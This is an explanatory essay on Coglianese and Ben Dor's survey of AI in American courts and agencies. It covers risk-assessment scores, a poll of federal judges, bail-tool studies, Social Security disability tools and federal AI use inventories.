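# Coglianese and Ben Dor's survey of AI in American courts and government agencies

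## The article and how its survey was made

In 2021 Cary Coglianese and Lavi Ben Dor published *AI in Adjudication and Administration*, a survey of AI in American courts and government agencies, in the Brooklyn Law Review (volume 86, starting at page 791). "Adjudication" in the title means the work of the courts, and "administration" means the work of agencies that pay benefits, run programs, inspect and enforce. The labels overlap a little, since agencies also decide individual cases. Courts and agencies make an enormous number of individual decisions, such as whether a defendant goes home before trial, whether an applicant for benefits counts as disabled, and which building a city's inspectors visit next. Officials have used computers to help with such work for decades. More recently some have turned to machine learning, in which a computer finds a predictive pattern in past data without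 a person specifying the form of the model.

Coglianese held a chair at the University of Pennsylvania's law school (Penn Carey Law) and directed its Penn Program on Regulation. The school describes his field as administrative law (the law governing how agencies act) and how governments regulate. Ben Dor had recently graduated from the same school. He received his law degree in 2020, after serving as an executive editor of its law review, and clerked for a federal appeals judge in 2021, according to *Lavi Ben Dor*, his profile at Gibson Dunn, the law firm he later joined.

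While the article was awaiting publication, Coglianese was also writing a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on their procedures. In the report, *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning* (2020), he thanks Ben Dor for contributing to the project and cites the forthcoming article for its account of state and local governments. The two works are closely related, and the report helps clarify the article and Coglianese's position. He had argued since 2017, with David Lehr, that existing administrative law contains no general bar to machine learning in government. His sympathy for such use matters more for the article's closing judgment than for its list of tools.

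Coglianese and Ben Dor set out to describe which digital tools, and in particular which machine-learning tools, American courts and agencies were using at the time.

### What the article found

Coglianese and Ben Dor found no fully automated decision-making in either the courts or the agencies. They found no machine learning in use in the federal and state courts, but did find what they called "building blocks" toward it. Courts had digitized their records, which could later supply data for an algorithm. Online dispute resolution, in which parties negotiate or settle on web platforms without going to a courtroom, was growing both inside and outside the courts. Officials making bail, sentencing and parole decisions were already consulting risk assessment tools that did not use machine learning, such as those that estimate the chance that a defendant will be rearrested. Agencies were much more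 willing to use machine learning, and used it to deliver services, manage programs and choose targets for enforcement. Coglianese and Ben Dor thought that steps already under way could lead to automated, machine-learning decisions in the relatively near future. They noted that the tools had begun to raise concerns, and concluded that the technology shows "much future promise" if governments manage it responsibly.

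The first of these findings is more accurate as a claim about decisions on a particular person's liberty, money or legal status, which is presumably what Coglianese and Ben Dor meant. If an automated decision is any decision that takes effect without a person making or approving it, American governments were making such decisions well before 2021. Coglianese himself describes a Los Angeles system that analyzes traffic patterns and turns the street signals red or green on its own.

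A review in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors discuss recent scholarship, repeats the article's contrast between courts and agencies. The review narrows it to federal agencies and the Article III courts, the federal courts whose judges hold office for life. The article's comparison also includes state courts, which handle most of the country's criminal cases.

### Fixed scores and learning algorithms

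American judges were already reading risk scores around 2020. Whether that means courts were using machine learning depends heavily on how one classifies those scores.

Suppose a county wants to estimate whether a defendant, if released, will miss a court date. It adopts a score with three factors. A defendant gets two points for being under 25, one point for each prior arrest up to a maximum of three, and two points for having missed a court date before:

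$$S = 2A + \min(P, 3) + 2M$$

Here A is 1 if the defendant is under 25 and 0 otherwise, P is the number of prior arrests, and M is 1 if the defendant has missed a court date and 0 otherwise. The county labels totals of 0 to 2 low risk, 3 or 4 medium, and 5 to 7 high. A 22-year-old with two prior arrests and a missed date scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which is high. A 40-year-old with the same record scores 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, which is medium. The missed date adds two points in both cases, and that weight stays the same unless someone changes the formula. A defense lawyer who doubts the total can check it by hand.

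To continue the invented example, the county gives a learning algorithm the records of 20,000 past defendants, including their ages, prior arrests, earlier missed court dates and whether each one appeared. The algorithm builds a decision tree by comparing many ways of dividing the defendants into groups and keeping the divisions that best separate those who appeared from those who did not. It first divides them at age 27, then divides the younger group by whether they had an earlier missed date on record. Of the younger defendants who had one, 45 percent failed to appear again, compared with 15 percent of those who did not. In the older group, about 12 percent failed to appear whether or not they had missed a date before.

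The forecast is now 45 percent for the 22-year-old and 12 percent for the 40-year-old. No one chose 27 as the dividing age or decided that a missed date should count against the young and hardly at all against the old. Someone could have written that rule into the points score, but would have had to think of it first. If the county runs the algorithm again on next year's records, the dividing age may change.

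A clerk could still follow a single tree with three inputs. Many working systems combine hundreds of trees or pass the data through the layers of a neural network. Coglianese writes in his 2020 report that people find it virtually impossible to work out how these algorithms arrived at their models. People still pick the learning method, supply the data and tune the process, but they don't choose the model's form or the variables that matter most. They therefore lose the ability to state a simple reason for each result, which is a real loss for a court because it owes people reasons.

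The distinction is less clear once we ask how developers set weights such as the two points for youth. According to *Risk Assessment*, an explainer from the criminal-justice news site The Appeal, they take a table of past cases that lists each person's characteristics and whether police rearrested that person within, say, two years. They then calculate how much each characteristic should count toward the prediction. The Appeal calls this training the model and notes that in machine learning the same procedure is called supervised learning. A developer might fit a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that converts a weighted sum into a probability, then round the weights to whole points and freeze them, so the finished score is fixed even though its weights came from data.

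Under Coglianese's definition, the frozen score is still not machine learning, because a person chose the factors and decided to add them up. Someone using The Appeal's vocabulary could fairly call the same tool a trained model. The finding that courts had deployed no machine learning therefore partly depends on how the term is defined. Coglianese's definition is reasonable because a lawyer can check and contest a published sum in a way that isn't possible with a thousand decision trees. But the distinction works only where the formula is public. As The Appeal points out, private companies build some of these tools and keep their workings secret. An outsider may then be unable to tell whether a tool counts as machine learning.

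The distinction also matters less for accuracy than one might expect. The Appeal cites research by Jongbin Jung and colleagues on predicting who will fail to appear in court, in which much simpler algorithms did nearly as well as complex machine-learning models. If that holds generally, a court with a decent points score has little to gain by replacing it with a learning system. Many courts may therefore keep their fixed scores, although the phrase "building blocks" presents such scores as a step toward something else.

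### What a canvass can show

Coglianese and Ben Dor call their survey a canvass, and the abstract on Coglianese's publications page calls it a "status report". A canvass collects already reported uses and sorts them by who uses the tool and for what. It does not draw a random sample or test the tools.

The 2020 report gives a fair idea of the material behind the survey. Coglianese cites the article when he says that officials in Flint, Michigan, use machine-learning predictions to decide which pipes to replace first, because old pipes were adding lead to the city's water. He cites it again, along with a story in the trade magazine *Government Technology*, when he says that New York City uses machine learning to identify potentially unsafe buildings and send inspectors to them. For similar examples in other cities, he relies on newspaper and magazine stories, such as a *New York Times* piece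 on Los Angeles's traffic lights.

Material of this kind is good evidence that a particular use of AI exists. One reliable account of the New York inspections is enough to show that an American city has used machine learning to direct its enforcement. If the account describes the method, it also shows whether the city's tool is a learning algorithm or something simpler, such as a spreadsheet. A sorted list of real cases was useful because a good deal of the earlier writing on the subject was speculation.

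The survey is poor evidence of how common a use of AI is. The United States has tens of thousands of local governments, and finding a use in Flint and New York does not establish whether fifty other cities do the same or none. The survey also cannot show whether the tools work. Journalists tend to write about a new system when a city launches it, and they usually include the city's own hopes for it. If officials quietly drop the pilot a year later, it may never get a second story. Coglianese acknowledges in his report that many new applications in the public sector cannot yet support long-term conclusions about their accuracy.

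Some uses go unreported. Reported cases tend to be tools that an agency is proud of or that a journalist or lawsuit has exposed. Routine back-office programs attract neither kind of attention, and an agency may not know that a product it bought uses machine learning.

This last gap affects some of the article's findings more than others. The claim that agencies use machine learning rests on examples, so missing some does not weaken it. The claim that courts had deployed no machine learning is supported only to the extent that such a use would have come to light. A court that let software set bail with no judge involved would surely have made the news, but a learning model inside a scoring product, or in an office at the edge of the court system, could more easily have escaped notice. Probation is the obvious place to look. Coglianese's report cites a 2009 study by Richard Berk and colleagues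 that used statistical learning to forecast murder among people on probation and parole, though a published forecast is not the same as a deployed tool. Courts run the probation service in some states and an executive agency runs it in others, so the same tool could count as the judiciary's first use of machine learning in one state and as another agency use in the next.

The article's claim of "much future promise" has a different basis, since a list of tools cannot show that they are promising. In the 2020 report, Coglianese bases the case for machine learning on a comparison with human officials. One of his examples is a 2011 study of a Social Security office in Dallas, where individual judges granted anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of disability claims. (The Social Security Administration sharply disputed parts of that study.) He argues that an algorithm should be judged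 by whether it would do better than this, not by whether it would be free of bias, a standard no human system meets. This is a serious argument and a good reason to run trials, but it does not predict their results, so "promise" in the article should be taken to mean only that trials are worth running.

### The benchmark

Coglianese and Ben Dor offered their survey as a benchmark against which later writers could measure the growth of AI in the public sector, but a canvass is not designed to produce the count that such a benchmark would normally include. Researchers at Stanford and New York University had reported 157 uses at 64 federal agencies in February 2020. In *Cataloging the use of AI/ML Tools in the Federal Government*, Coglianese and Fu (2023) used that count as the starting point for a later project. Federal agencies have since had to publish inventories of their AI uses, which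 listed roughly 700 in 2023 and 2,133 in 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. None of these figures can be compared with the 2021 article to calculate a rate of growth.

The article makes dated statements about kinds of use that are easy to check against later events. According to the article, around 2020 no American court had deployed machine learning, and no court or agency had handed a decision entirely to a machine. One well-documented counterexample to either statement would show that it is out of date or was wrong to begin with. The claim that agencies were "much more willing" than courts is harder to track because the article doesn't specify the size of the difference.

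## Courts: documents, a poll of judges and field studies

The three "building blocks" that Coglianese and Ben Dor found in American courts differ considerably in how close they come to automation. Digitized records provide data that an algorithm can use. Online dispute resolution moves a procedure onto software, and a risk score already gives the judge something close to an answer.

### Three building blocks

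Courts build up digital records as lawyers file electronically and clerks log each filing, hearing and ruling in an electronic docket. The federal courts do this nationwide, and the public can read most of the records through PACER, an online service that charges by the page. With enough of these records, a developer could train a model to sort new filings or predict how a judge will rule.

American courts mostly lack uniformity. In *JudgeGPT* (2025), Ferrari, Narang and Chien compare the United States with Brazil and China. Brazil's judiciary committed to digital records under strong central leadership, and its courts now build their own generative AI systems, which produce text on request. American courts govern themselves piecemeal, and they have adopted fewer systems built specifically for courts and run more pilots and local experiments. Their records are also incomplete, because a docket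 shows whether a released defendant came back to court but not whether a jailed one would have.

Online dispute resolution began in commerce, on sites such as eBay. The parties can bargain at different times of day, and some platforms also bring in a mediator or help a person work out what claim they have. Engstrom's *Civil Justice at the Crossroads* (2023) counts about 200 state and local court jurisdictions that had adopted or piloted such a platform, after a surge during the pandemic. Schmitz and Zeleznikow's *Intelligent Legal Tech to Empower Self-Represented Litigants* (2021) reports that courts have moved traffic tickets, debt collection and even divorce online. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Can Make Local Courts More Efficient* (2019) gives the example of a University of Michigan project that lets people facing warrants, fines and minor charges resolve them with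 the government online.

eBay shows how far this can go. In an interview for Judicature's *AI in the Courts* (2024), Coglianese described its dispute system as totally automated. Customers who use it reportedly return to the site more often than customers who never had a dispute. He granted that courts do something different, and the difference is large. eBay writes its own refund rules and its users agree to them, whereas a court applies public law to defendants who never chose to be there. A platform that only carries offers back and forth also contains no prediction. Someone would have to add one, perhaps a forecast of how each side would fare before a judge. That could help a lot of people, since by Engstrom's account at least one side has no lawyer in roughly three-quarters of state civil cases.

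Risk assessment tools come closest to making decisions. Courts in several states use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) before trial. It combines nine factors, including age and past misconduct, into three scores, for the risk of a new conviction, a new violent conviction and a missed court date. According to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*, a reprint of a Brookings Institution report, a framework then turns the scores into recommended release conditions, which the judge may disregard. Software exists that would let a court automate release by having the recommendation take effect unless a judge objected, but courts lack legal permission to do this.

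These tools also lack the learning part. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk tools in criminal justice. The PSA's developers, they report, appear to have estimated its weights by logistic regression and rounded them to whole numbers. The company behind COMPAS, a well-known commercial tool, discloses little, but attempts to reconstruct its method point to a similar weighted sum. (Coglianese makes the same point about the tool in the *Loomis* case: the company's secrecy made it a black box, and machine learning had nothing to do with it.)

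Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one real-world use of advanced machine learning in this field, a model at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole that combines many decision trees. Richard Berk described it in 2017. A parole board is an executive agency, so this example doesn't contradict the finding about courts. But Coglianese and Ben Dor list parole among the decisions that draw on tools that don't use machine learning, and at least one parole tool in Pennsylvania already did. Machine learning may be rare in this field because risk tools work from a short list of facts such as age, record and pending charges, while the technique helps most with rich data like images and text.

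### What federal judges report

The finding that courts had deployed no machine learning predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on machine learning, and federal judges now use them. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues listed 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew 502 at random, in proportion to the number of each type. They emailed the sample a questionnaire in December 2025 and received 112 replies.

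Of those 112 judges, 61.6 percent had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their judicial work, but few used them often (5.4 percent daily and 17 percent weekly). AI features in Westlaw, a legal research database, were the most popular (38.4 percent), ahead of ChatGPT (28.6 percent). The most common task was legal research (30 percent), followed by document review (15.5 percent). Only 1.8 percent used AI to draft orders, opinions or other documents filed in cases, and the same share said they used it to "make decisions".

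That last figure amounts to two judges out of 110. Given sampling error alone, the number among the 1,738 judges could be anywhere from about 4 to about 110. The questionnaire did not explain what making a decision with AI meant, and ticking that box doesn't establish that any ruling took effect without a judge's approval. The poll therefore doesn't contradict the article's finding of no fully automated decisions.

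Coglianese and Ben Dor's finding on machine learning is out of date, though the two studies measured slightly different things. Coglianese and Ben Dor looked for tools that courts had deployed, while Jaitley and colleagues asked what individual judges use. Machine learning can enter chambers without any court having decided to adopt it, as when a judge opens ChatGPT or a vendor adds an AI answer to a research subscription the court already pays for.

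The poll gives two figures for judges who do not use AI. When asked about twelve named tools, 43 judges (38.4 percent) answered "never" to all of them. When asked about tasks, 56 (50.9 percent) chose "I don't use AI in my work". The figures differ because fifteen judges reported using some tool on the first question but no AI on the second. Seven of them used a tool rarely, five monthly and three weekly. Adding the fifteen to the 43 gives 58, two more than the 56 who reported no use. The two judges who skipped the second question would explain that difference if both were non-users.

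Jaitley and colleagues put the inconsistency down to oversight, infrequent use or both. Some judges may also not think of a Westlaw feature as "using AI". One respondent asked whether text prediction would count. Between about half and three-fifths of the judges who replied had probably used AI at work.

The response rate, 22.3 percent, is a bigger problem. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error, not bias from the 390 judges who did not reply. If 45 percent of those judges had used an AI tool, the true figure for the whole sample would be 49 percent instead of 62 percent. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to reply, or those who use it may have preferred not to, and the data don't show which.

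Response rates varied by type of judge, from 11.8 percent of appeals judges (six people) to 33.7 percent of bankruptcy judges. Weighting each type by its actual share of the bench lowers the share who answered "never" only slightly, from 38 to about 37 percent, although the appeals part of that calculation is shaky because it rests on six replies.

Even so, a random sample with many refusals is far better than a group chosen for its interest in the subject. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report on a survey of early adopters, in which every participating judge used generative AI.

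Formal rules on judges' own use of AI are recent and fairly loose. The Administrative Office of the US Courts issued interim guidance in July 2025 that allows judges to use AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. New York's Unified Court System has an interim policy that limits judges and staff to approved generative AI tools and requires training, which its advisory committee covers in an annual report (UCS, 2026). Five judges and a professor had already written voluntary guidelines for chambers, *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025). The American Judicature Society (2025) still found American AI governance fragmented, with gaps in awareness of the courts' own exposure to AI.

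In practice, judges set much of the AI policy for their own chambers. A third of those polled permit or encourage AI use by the people who work for them, 20.4 percent formally prohibit it, 17.6 percent discourage it and 24.1 percent have no official policy. Judges use these labels differently. LawNext, a legal technology news site, quotes a judge who "formally prohibits" AI yet lets clerks use it in Westlaw for legal research, which another judge would call permission. Several judges did not know whether their staff used AI at all, which is risky. Two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help draft orders that turned out to contain errors, according to PYMNTS, citing Reuters.

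### What risk scores do to decisions

The poll did not cover risk scores, which courts have used for much longer and researchers have studied extensively. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi sort that research by three questions: whether a tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better when they have it. A tool can predict well without outperforming judges or improving their decisions.

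Researchers usually measure how well a tool predicts offending by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen defendant who went on to offend a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool gives 1. A 2021 review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values from 0.64 to 0.73, so their predictions were useful but far from certain. "Offending" here usually means rearrest or reconviction, which both depend partly on where police look for crime.

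Simple accuracy can be a misleading measure of a risk tool. Law360's *Coin Toss* reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing tool will be right about 66 percent of the time and compares this with 50 percent for a coin toss. But if a third of the people the tool scores reoffend, someone who predicts that none of them will is right about 67 percent of the time.

A single accuracy figure also cannot settle whether a tool is fair. Suppose police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. In each group, the tool flags 60 percent of the people who are later rearrested, and 60 percent of the people it flags are rearrested. The tool performs equally on these two measures, but its false alarm rates differ. In the first group, it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people who are not rearrested, or 40 percent. In the second, it wrongly flags 8 of 80, or 10 percent. When rearrest rates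 differ between groups, no tool can equalize all three measures unless it predicts perfectly.

Comparing tools with judges is harder because court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), whose study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss at length, found a way around much of this problem. They studied bail cases that were randomly assigned to judges, under a law that let judges consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Because some judges release more people than others, the researchers could use defendants released by lenient judges to estimate what similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have done. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions.

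They then compared the judges with a machine-learning model. Judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. The judges seemed to give too much weight to the current charge, and so released high-risk people when it was minor. In simulation, the model could cut crime, measured mainly as missed court dates, by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

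This is about the best evidence available for Coglianese's argument that algorithms should be compared with real human officials. But it concerns an algorithm that no court was using, and it assumes that judges would follow its recommendations. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) studied the PSA, which courts do use, and found a less favorable result. The PSA's recommendations had a higher false-positive rate than the decisions judges made without it, which suggests that it recommended cash bail too often.

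Ben-Michael and colleagues also drew on the first randomized field trial of such a tool, with a sample of 1,891. Judges saw the PSA's recommendation in some cases and not in others. When they saw it, they followed it 70 percent of the time, but their rates of wrongly harsh and wrongly lenient decisions did not differ significantly from those in the other cases. The 70 percent figure alone doesn't show that the recommendation influenced judges, because a judge and a score that both rely on the defendant's record will often agree anyway. The trial could have missed a small effect. An earlier review of 22 non-randomized studies found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but the reviewers rated that evidence as weak because more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias.

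The effects are small partly because judges often overrule the tools, with varying skill. Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025) found that some of the 62 judges they examined outperformed the algorithm when they overruled it. These judges seemed to make good use of details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, although having such an address predicted little. In Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants. The tool's influence also shrank over time, which is hard to reconcile with the common fear that judges will come to defer to machines.

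Pennsylvania's judges ignored the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which came into use in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials about it for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The instrument is a fixed points score from 0 to 18. For people at low or high risk, it produces a recommendation that the judge seek more information, typically a background report that might support an alternative sentence.

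Judges called the tool "useless" and "a waste of time". Even firm supporters of risk assessment disliked it, so Pruss looks to institutions more than fear of technology for an explanation. Counties had different practices for ordering background reports, and judges received poor information about the tool. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had also reduced what the tool displayed. Judges now see the same words, "Additional Information", for both low-risk and high-risk defendants, so it is understandable that they ignore them.

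The interviewees included only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached. Those who agreed probably knew more about risk tools than their colleagues, which makes their indifference more telling. The sentencing commission's own analysis also found no effect on sentences.

Lawyers have neglected better software too, so poor design can't fully explain the neglect. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms* (2026), Abrams, Collopy and colleagues gave public defenders a program that predicted sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and the program predicted sentences more accurately than they did, but they used it so little that the researchers could not measure its effect on sentencing. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked facts they had, and many saw too little benefit to change how they worked. The experiment is also a reason to be cautious about polls,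 because the defenders' stated interest in the tool was a poor guide to their use of it.

Each kind of evidence shows something different about Pennsylvania's sentencing instrument. Documents show that the state adopted it, with a 2010 statute, a 2019 vote and a statewide launch. A poll would show how many judges say they consult it. Researchers needed interviews and sentencing data to establish that it had changed almost nothing. Coglianese and Ben Dor's survey draws on documents, so its "building blocks" are tools that courts have acquired, whether or not judges consider them.

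## Agencies: collected examples and systematic counts

By 2020 American agencies were using machine learning itself, not just its building blocks. Coglianese and Ben Dor group the uses into three purposes: delivering public services, managing government programs and choosing where to enforce the law. In most known cases, the software ranks or sorts items such as pipes, complaints or companies, and a person then acts on the result.

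### Services, programs and enforcement

The search for Flint's lead pipes, which Coglianese takes from the article, is a good example of a service. The city had poor records of which homes had lead pipes, so it often had to dig to find out, and money spent on a wasted dig could have replaced a pipe elsewhere. *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018) describes machine-learning models that estimated where lead was most likely, with each excavation adding a confirmed result to the data. Through 2017, excavations largely confirmed the predictions. In 2018 the city hired an engineering firm that disregarded the models' recommendations and set its own priorities.

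Managing a program often means organizing a large amount of work. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets far more complaints than its staff can handle, so it uses text-analysis software to categorize them and spot trends. Chicago forecasts vermin outbreaks and places bait accordingly. Coglianese takes both examples from sources other than the article. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard University site, describes a similar model for rats in Washington, D.C., where a data scientist on the project rode along with the rodent control team.

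The article's enforcement examples are New York's building inspections and predictive policing. An inspector who visits a building can see whether the model flagged it correctly. Predictive policing tools forecast where crime is likely (place-based) or who is likely to be involved (person-based). These forecasts are harder to check because police record more crime where they patrol more, so a forecast can produce the data that later seem to confirm it.

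The best-documented federal enforcement tools belong to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. Engstrom, Ho and colleagues (2020) describe several in *Government by Algorithm*, a report from Stanford and New York University. More than 7,000 companies file financial statements with the SEC. One tool learns from past filings to predict which companies may be manipulating their reported earnings, and staff weigh its output alongside other measures. To catch insider trading, the SEC uses software to pick out the announcements that might matter from those companies must file after major events. An examiner reviews these before anyone asks brokers for trading records. The investigators wanted reasons as well as risk scores, probably because they can't tell from a score alone what to look for.

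Los Angeles County began testing a predictive tool in 2014 to identify children at high risk of abuse, according to StateScoop's *Won’t somebody think of the children*. The county dropped it three years later because, officials said, it produced thousands of false positives. StateScoop also reported that the American Civil Liberties Union had counted at least 11 states where child-welfare agencies were using predictive analytics.

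### Disability claims at Social Security

The Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who can't work because of a medical condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death. In 2016 it received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and almost 700,000 went on to the hearing stage. A state office makes the first decision and reconsiders it on request. A claimant who loses there can appeal to one of the agency's administrative law judges, and then to its Appeals Council.

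*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) reports that most claimants who appealed between 2008 and 2019 waited over a year, and that nearly 110,000 people died before receiving a final decision. Kurt Glaze built one of the agency's AI tools, and his co-author Gerald Ray helped run the office behind several of them, so their chapter is well informed but not neutral.

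Every claim goes through the same five questions. Is the claimant working? Is the impairment severe and lasting enough? Is it as serious as one of roughly 200 impairments on an official list? If not, could the claimant do their old job? If they couldn't, could they do any other job? The Appeals Council mapped these questions into a decision tree with about 2,000 possible types of decision, which gave programmers an unusually firm basis for their software.

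The Council first tried grouping similar cases. Its adjudicators received cases at random and might have to look up different rules for each one. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar items without predefined labels, compared cases by facts such as the claimant's age, impairment and home state. Adjudicators kept their randomly assigned cases and received only a suggested order for working through them.

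The agency reported a 12 percent cut in processing time and a 7.5 percent drop in cases sent back for more work. But adjudicators chose whether to take part, so the participants may have been more motivated people who would have improved anyway. Engstrom and colleagues also could not tell how the agency had calculated these figures, and the agency used the tool for only a limited time.

Other tools prioritize claims that are likely to be approved. At the application stage, a predictive model picks out claims that look strong and easy to document, and an examiner in the state office decides each one. A 2010 rule let examiners approve these claims without consulting a medical expert but still required a consultation for denials, where a mistake harms the claimant most.

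At the hearing stage the agency used a simple learning method called naive Bayes, which multiplies together the evidence from each fact about a case. Suppose that 20 percent of claims end in an award. Among the awards, 60 percent of claimants are over 55 and 30 percent have a certain spinal condition. Among the denials, the figures are 30 percent and 10 percent. For a claimant over 55 who has the condition, the model calculates the odds of an award as

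$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.6}{0.3} \times \frac{0.3}{0.1} = 1.5$$

or a probability of 60 percent. The multiplication is valid only if age and the condition are unrelated within each group. If the condition mostly affects older people, the model counts some of the same evidence twice and the estimate comes out too high.

The agency's real model did overestimate, perhaps partly for other reasons. It marked 10 percent of cases as likely awards, and adjudicators granted significantly fewer. The agency hid the probabilities from adjudicators and used them only to decide whose case came up first. A bad estimate could therefore make someone wait longer but couldn't influence the adjudicator's decision.

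The most ambitious tool, Insight, checks draft decisions and can raise about 30 different flags. Glaze, an agency lawyer who became a programmer, designed it around the alerts he had wanted as an adjudicator. A simple flag marks a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist. A more complex one compares the claimant's physical abilities, as described in the draft, with the official requirements of a job. Some flags follow fixed rules and others use machine learning. The writer can correct the draft or ignore the flag, and the judge still decides the case.

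At hearings, the agency required staff to run Insight on fully favorable decisions but left it optional for unfavorable ones. When its Inspector General surveyed users, 80 percent found the flags accurate but only 30 percent thought the tool sped up their work. Internal studies associate Insight with better decisions, though Glaze and colleagues concede that formal evaluation has been limited. The government last updated the job descriptions Insight uses in the late 1990s, so a draft can pass the check and still rely on a job that barely exists. Engstrom and colleagues worry that writers will come to trust Insight and overlook the errors it has no flag for.

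The Social Security Administration (2024) still listed Insight as decision support in an inventory of its AI uses. A newer tool, IMAGEN, searches medical records and organizes the relevant parts for the person deciding a disability claim. A federal fund is helping pay for improvements to IMAGEN, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing*. Tools like this need records that a computer can read, and in 2020 most records reached the agency as images. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, quotes an official saying that a data-sharing network now delivers complete, structured records within seconds or minutes.

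Outsiders can't easily judge how well the newer tools work. Anonymous commenters on a May 2026 blog post, *Future Of AI At Social Security*, called IMAGEN "infantile" and "clumsy". Some of them appear to work for the agency, but their comments are weak evidence.

The agency says it processed 2.3 million claims in fiscal 2025 and cut the average time at the hearing level to 265 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. The Social Security Administration's *SSA Commissioner Briefs Social Security Advisory Board on Major Customer Service Improvements* reports a 33 percent drop in pending initial claims from a peak of 1.26 million in June 2024. The commissioner credits technology, but also better work with the states and a focus on efficiency, and the totals don't measure the effect of each.

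None of these accounts describes a disability decision that takes effect without a person's involvement. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *National Academy Task Force on AI, Emerging Tech & Disability Benefits*, an expert task force warned the agency in 2025 against cutting staff and counting on AI to fill the gap before it had safeguards in place. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which also decides disability claims, says that AI won't replace its claims processors. Robles (2026), in *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports that a member of Congress said some employees there had complained of incorrect output.

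### A systematic count

Engstrom and colleagues also tried to find out how common AI was across the federal government. They started from an official list of roughly 300 agencies, removed 125 with fewer than 400 employees and 21 military and intelligence bodies, and were left with 142. Between January and August 2019 they searched, mostly online, for evidence of AI use at each agency. Their sources included press releases, testimony to Congress and the reports that agencies must file on data mining. They also sent officials a survey, but web searches proved more reliable.

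They counted a use case if an agency had deployed, or considered deploying, machine learning for a core function. They left out pure research, conventional statistics and software that follows hand-written rules. They found 157 use cases at 64 agencies, or 45 percent of the 142. Their summary says these agencies "experimented" with AI, which overstates what some had done, because the 64 include agencies that were only planning to use it. Agencies had fully deployed only 53 of the 157 use cases.

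A few agencies accounted for much of the total, but their share depends on what counts as an agency. Engstrom and colleagues write that about 7 percent of the agencies, which would be ten, had 70 percent of the uses. But the ten agencies with the most uses on their own list, led by the Office of Justice Programs with 12 and the SEC with 10, had only 77 uses in all, or 49 percent. The 70 percent figure seems to come from counting whole departments, such as Health and Human Services, as single agencies.

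Computer scientists on the team then rated each use for technical sophistication. They counted a logistic regression on tabular data as lower, a carefully tuned random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) as medium, and deep learning with large neural networks as higher. Only 12 percent of uses clearly earned the top rating, partly because the public documents were too vague for the team to rate another 61 percent. Among the uses they could rate, 31 percent earned the top rating.

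Customs and Border Protection has denied using machine learning to score the risk posed by individual passengers, but one of its contractors advertises that it helps assess the risk of "travelers or cargo". The documents contained too little detail for Engstrom and colleagues to determine whether any passenger scores came from a learning algorithm or from fixed rules.

Because the Stanford and New York University team searched for every agency on a fixed list, they could report the share with public signs of AI use, which the canvass cannot provide. They found no such signs for 78 agencies, though some of those may have had tools that nobody had written about. The canvass may also not be fully independent of the count. Coglianese takes many of the federal examples in his 2020 report from the same team, and if the article does the same, its agreement with the count about federal agencies is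 little additional evidence.

The canvass is most valuable for state and local government, which the federal count leaves out. CITRIS Policy Lab's *The Future of Public Sector Work* (2020) also covers state and local government, but it too offers examples rather than a count, including chatbots and automated application processing in social services, and crime forecasting in policing.

### The official inventories

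Since a 2020 executive order, federal agencies have had to inventory their own AI uses, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* explains. Digital Government Hub's *2024 Federal Agency Inventories of AI Use Cases* dates the first inventories to June 2022. The 2025 edition lists 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services drove much of the recent growth, and FedScoop, a government technology news site, highlights an especially large jump at NASA.

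According to AI Analytics' unofficial register, *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, agencies label 445 of the uses, or 12 percent, as high-impact. That label carries extra duties such as testing and monitoring. FedScoop found that agencies varied widely in how many high-impact uses they disclosed. The 12 percent may therefore depend as much on how agencies apply the label as on how many risky tools they have.

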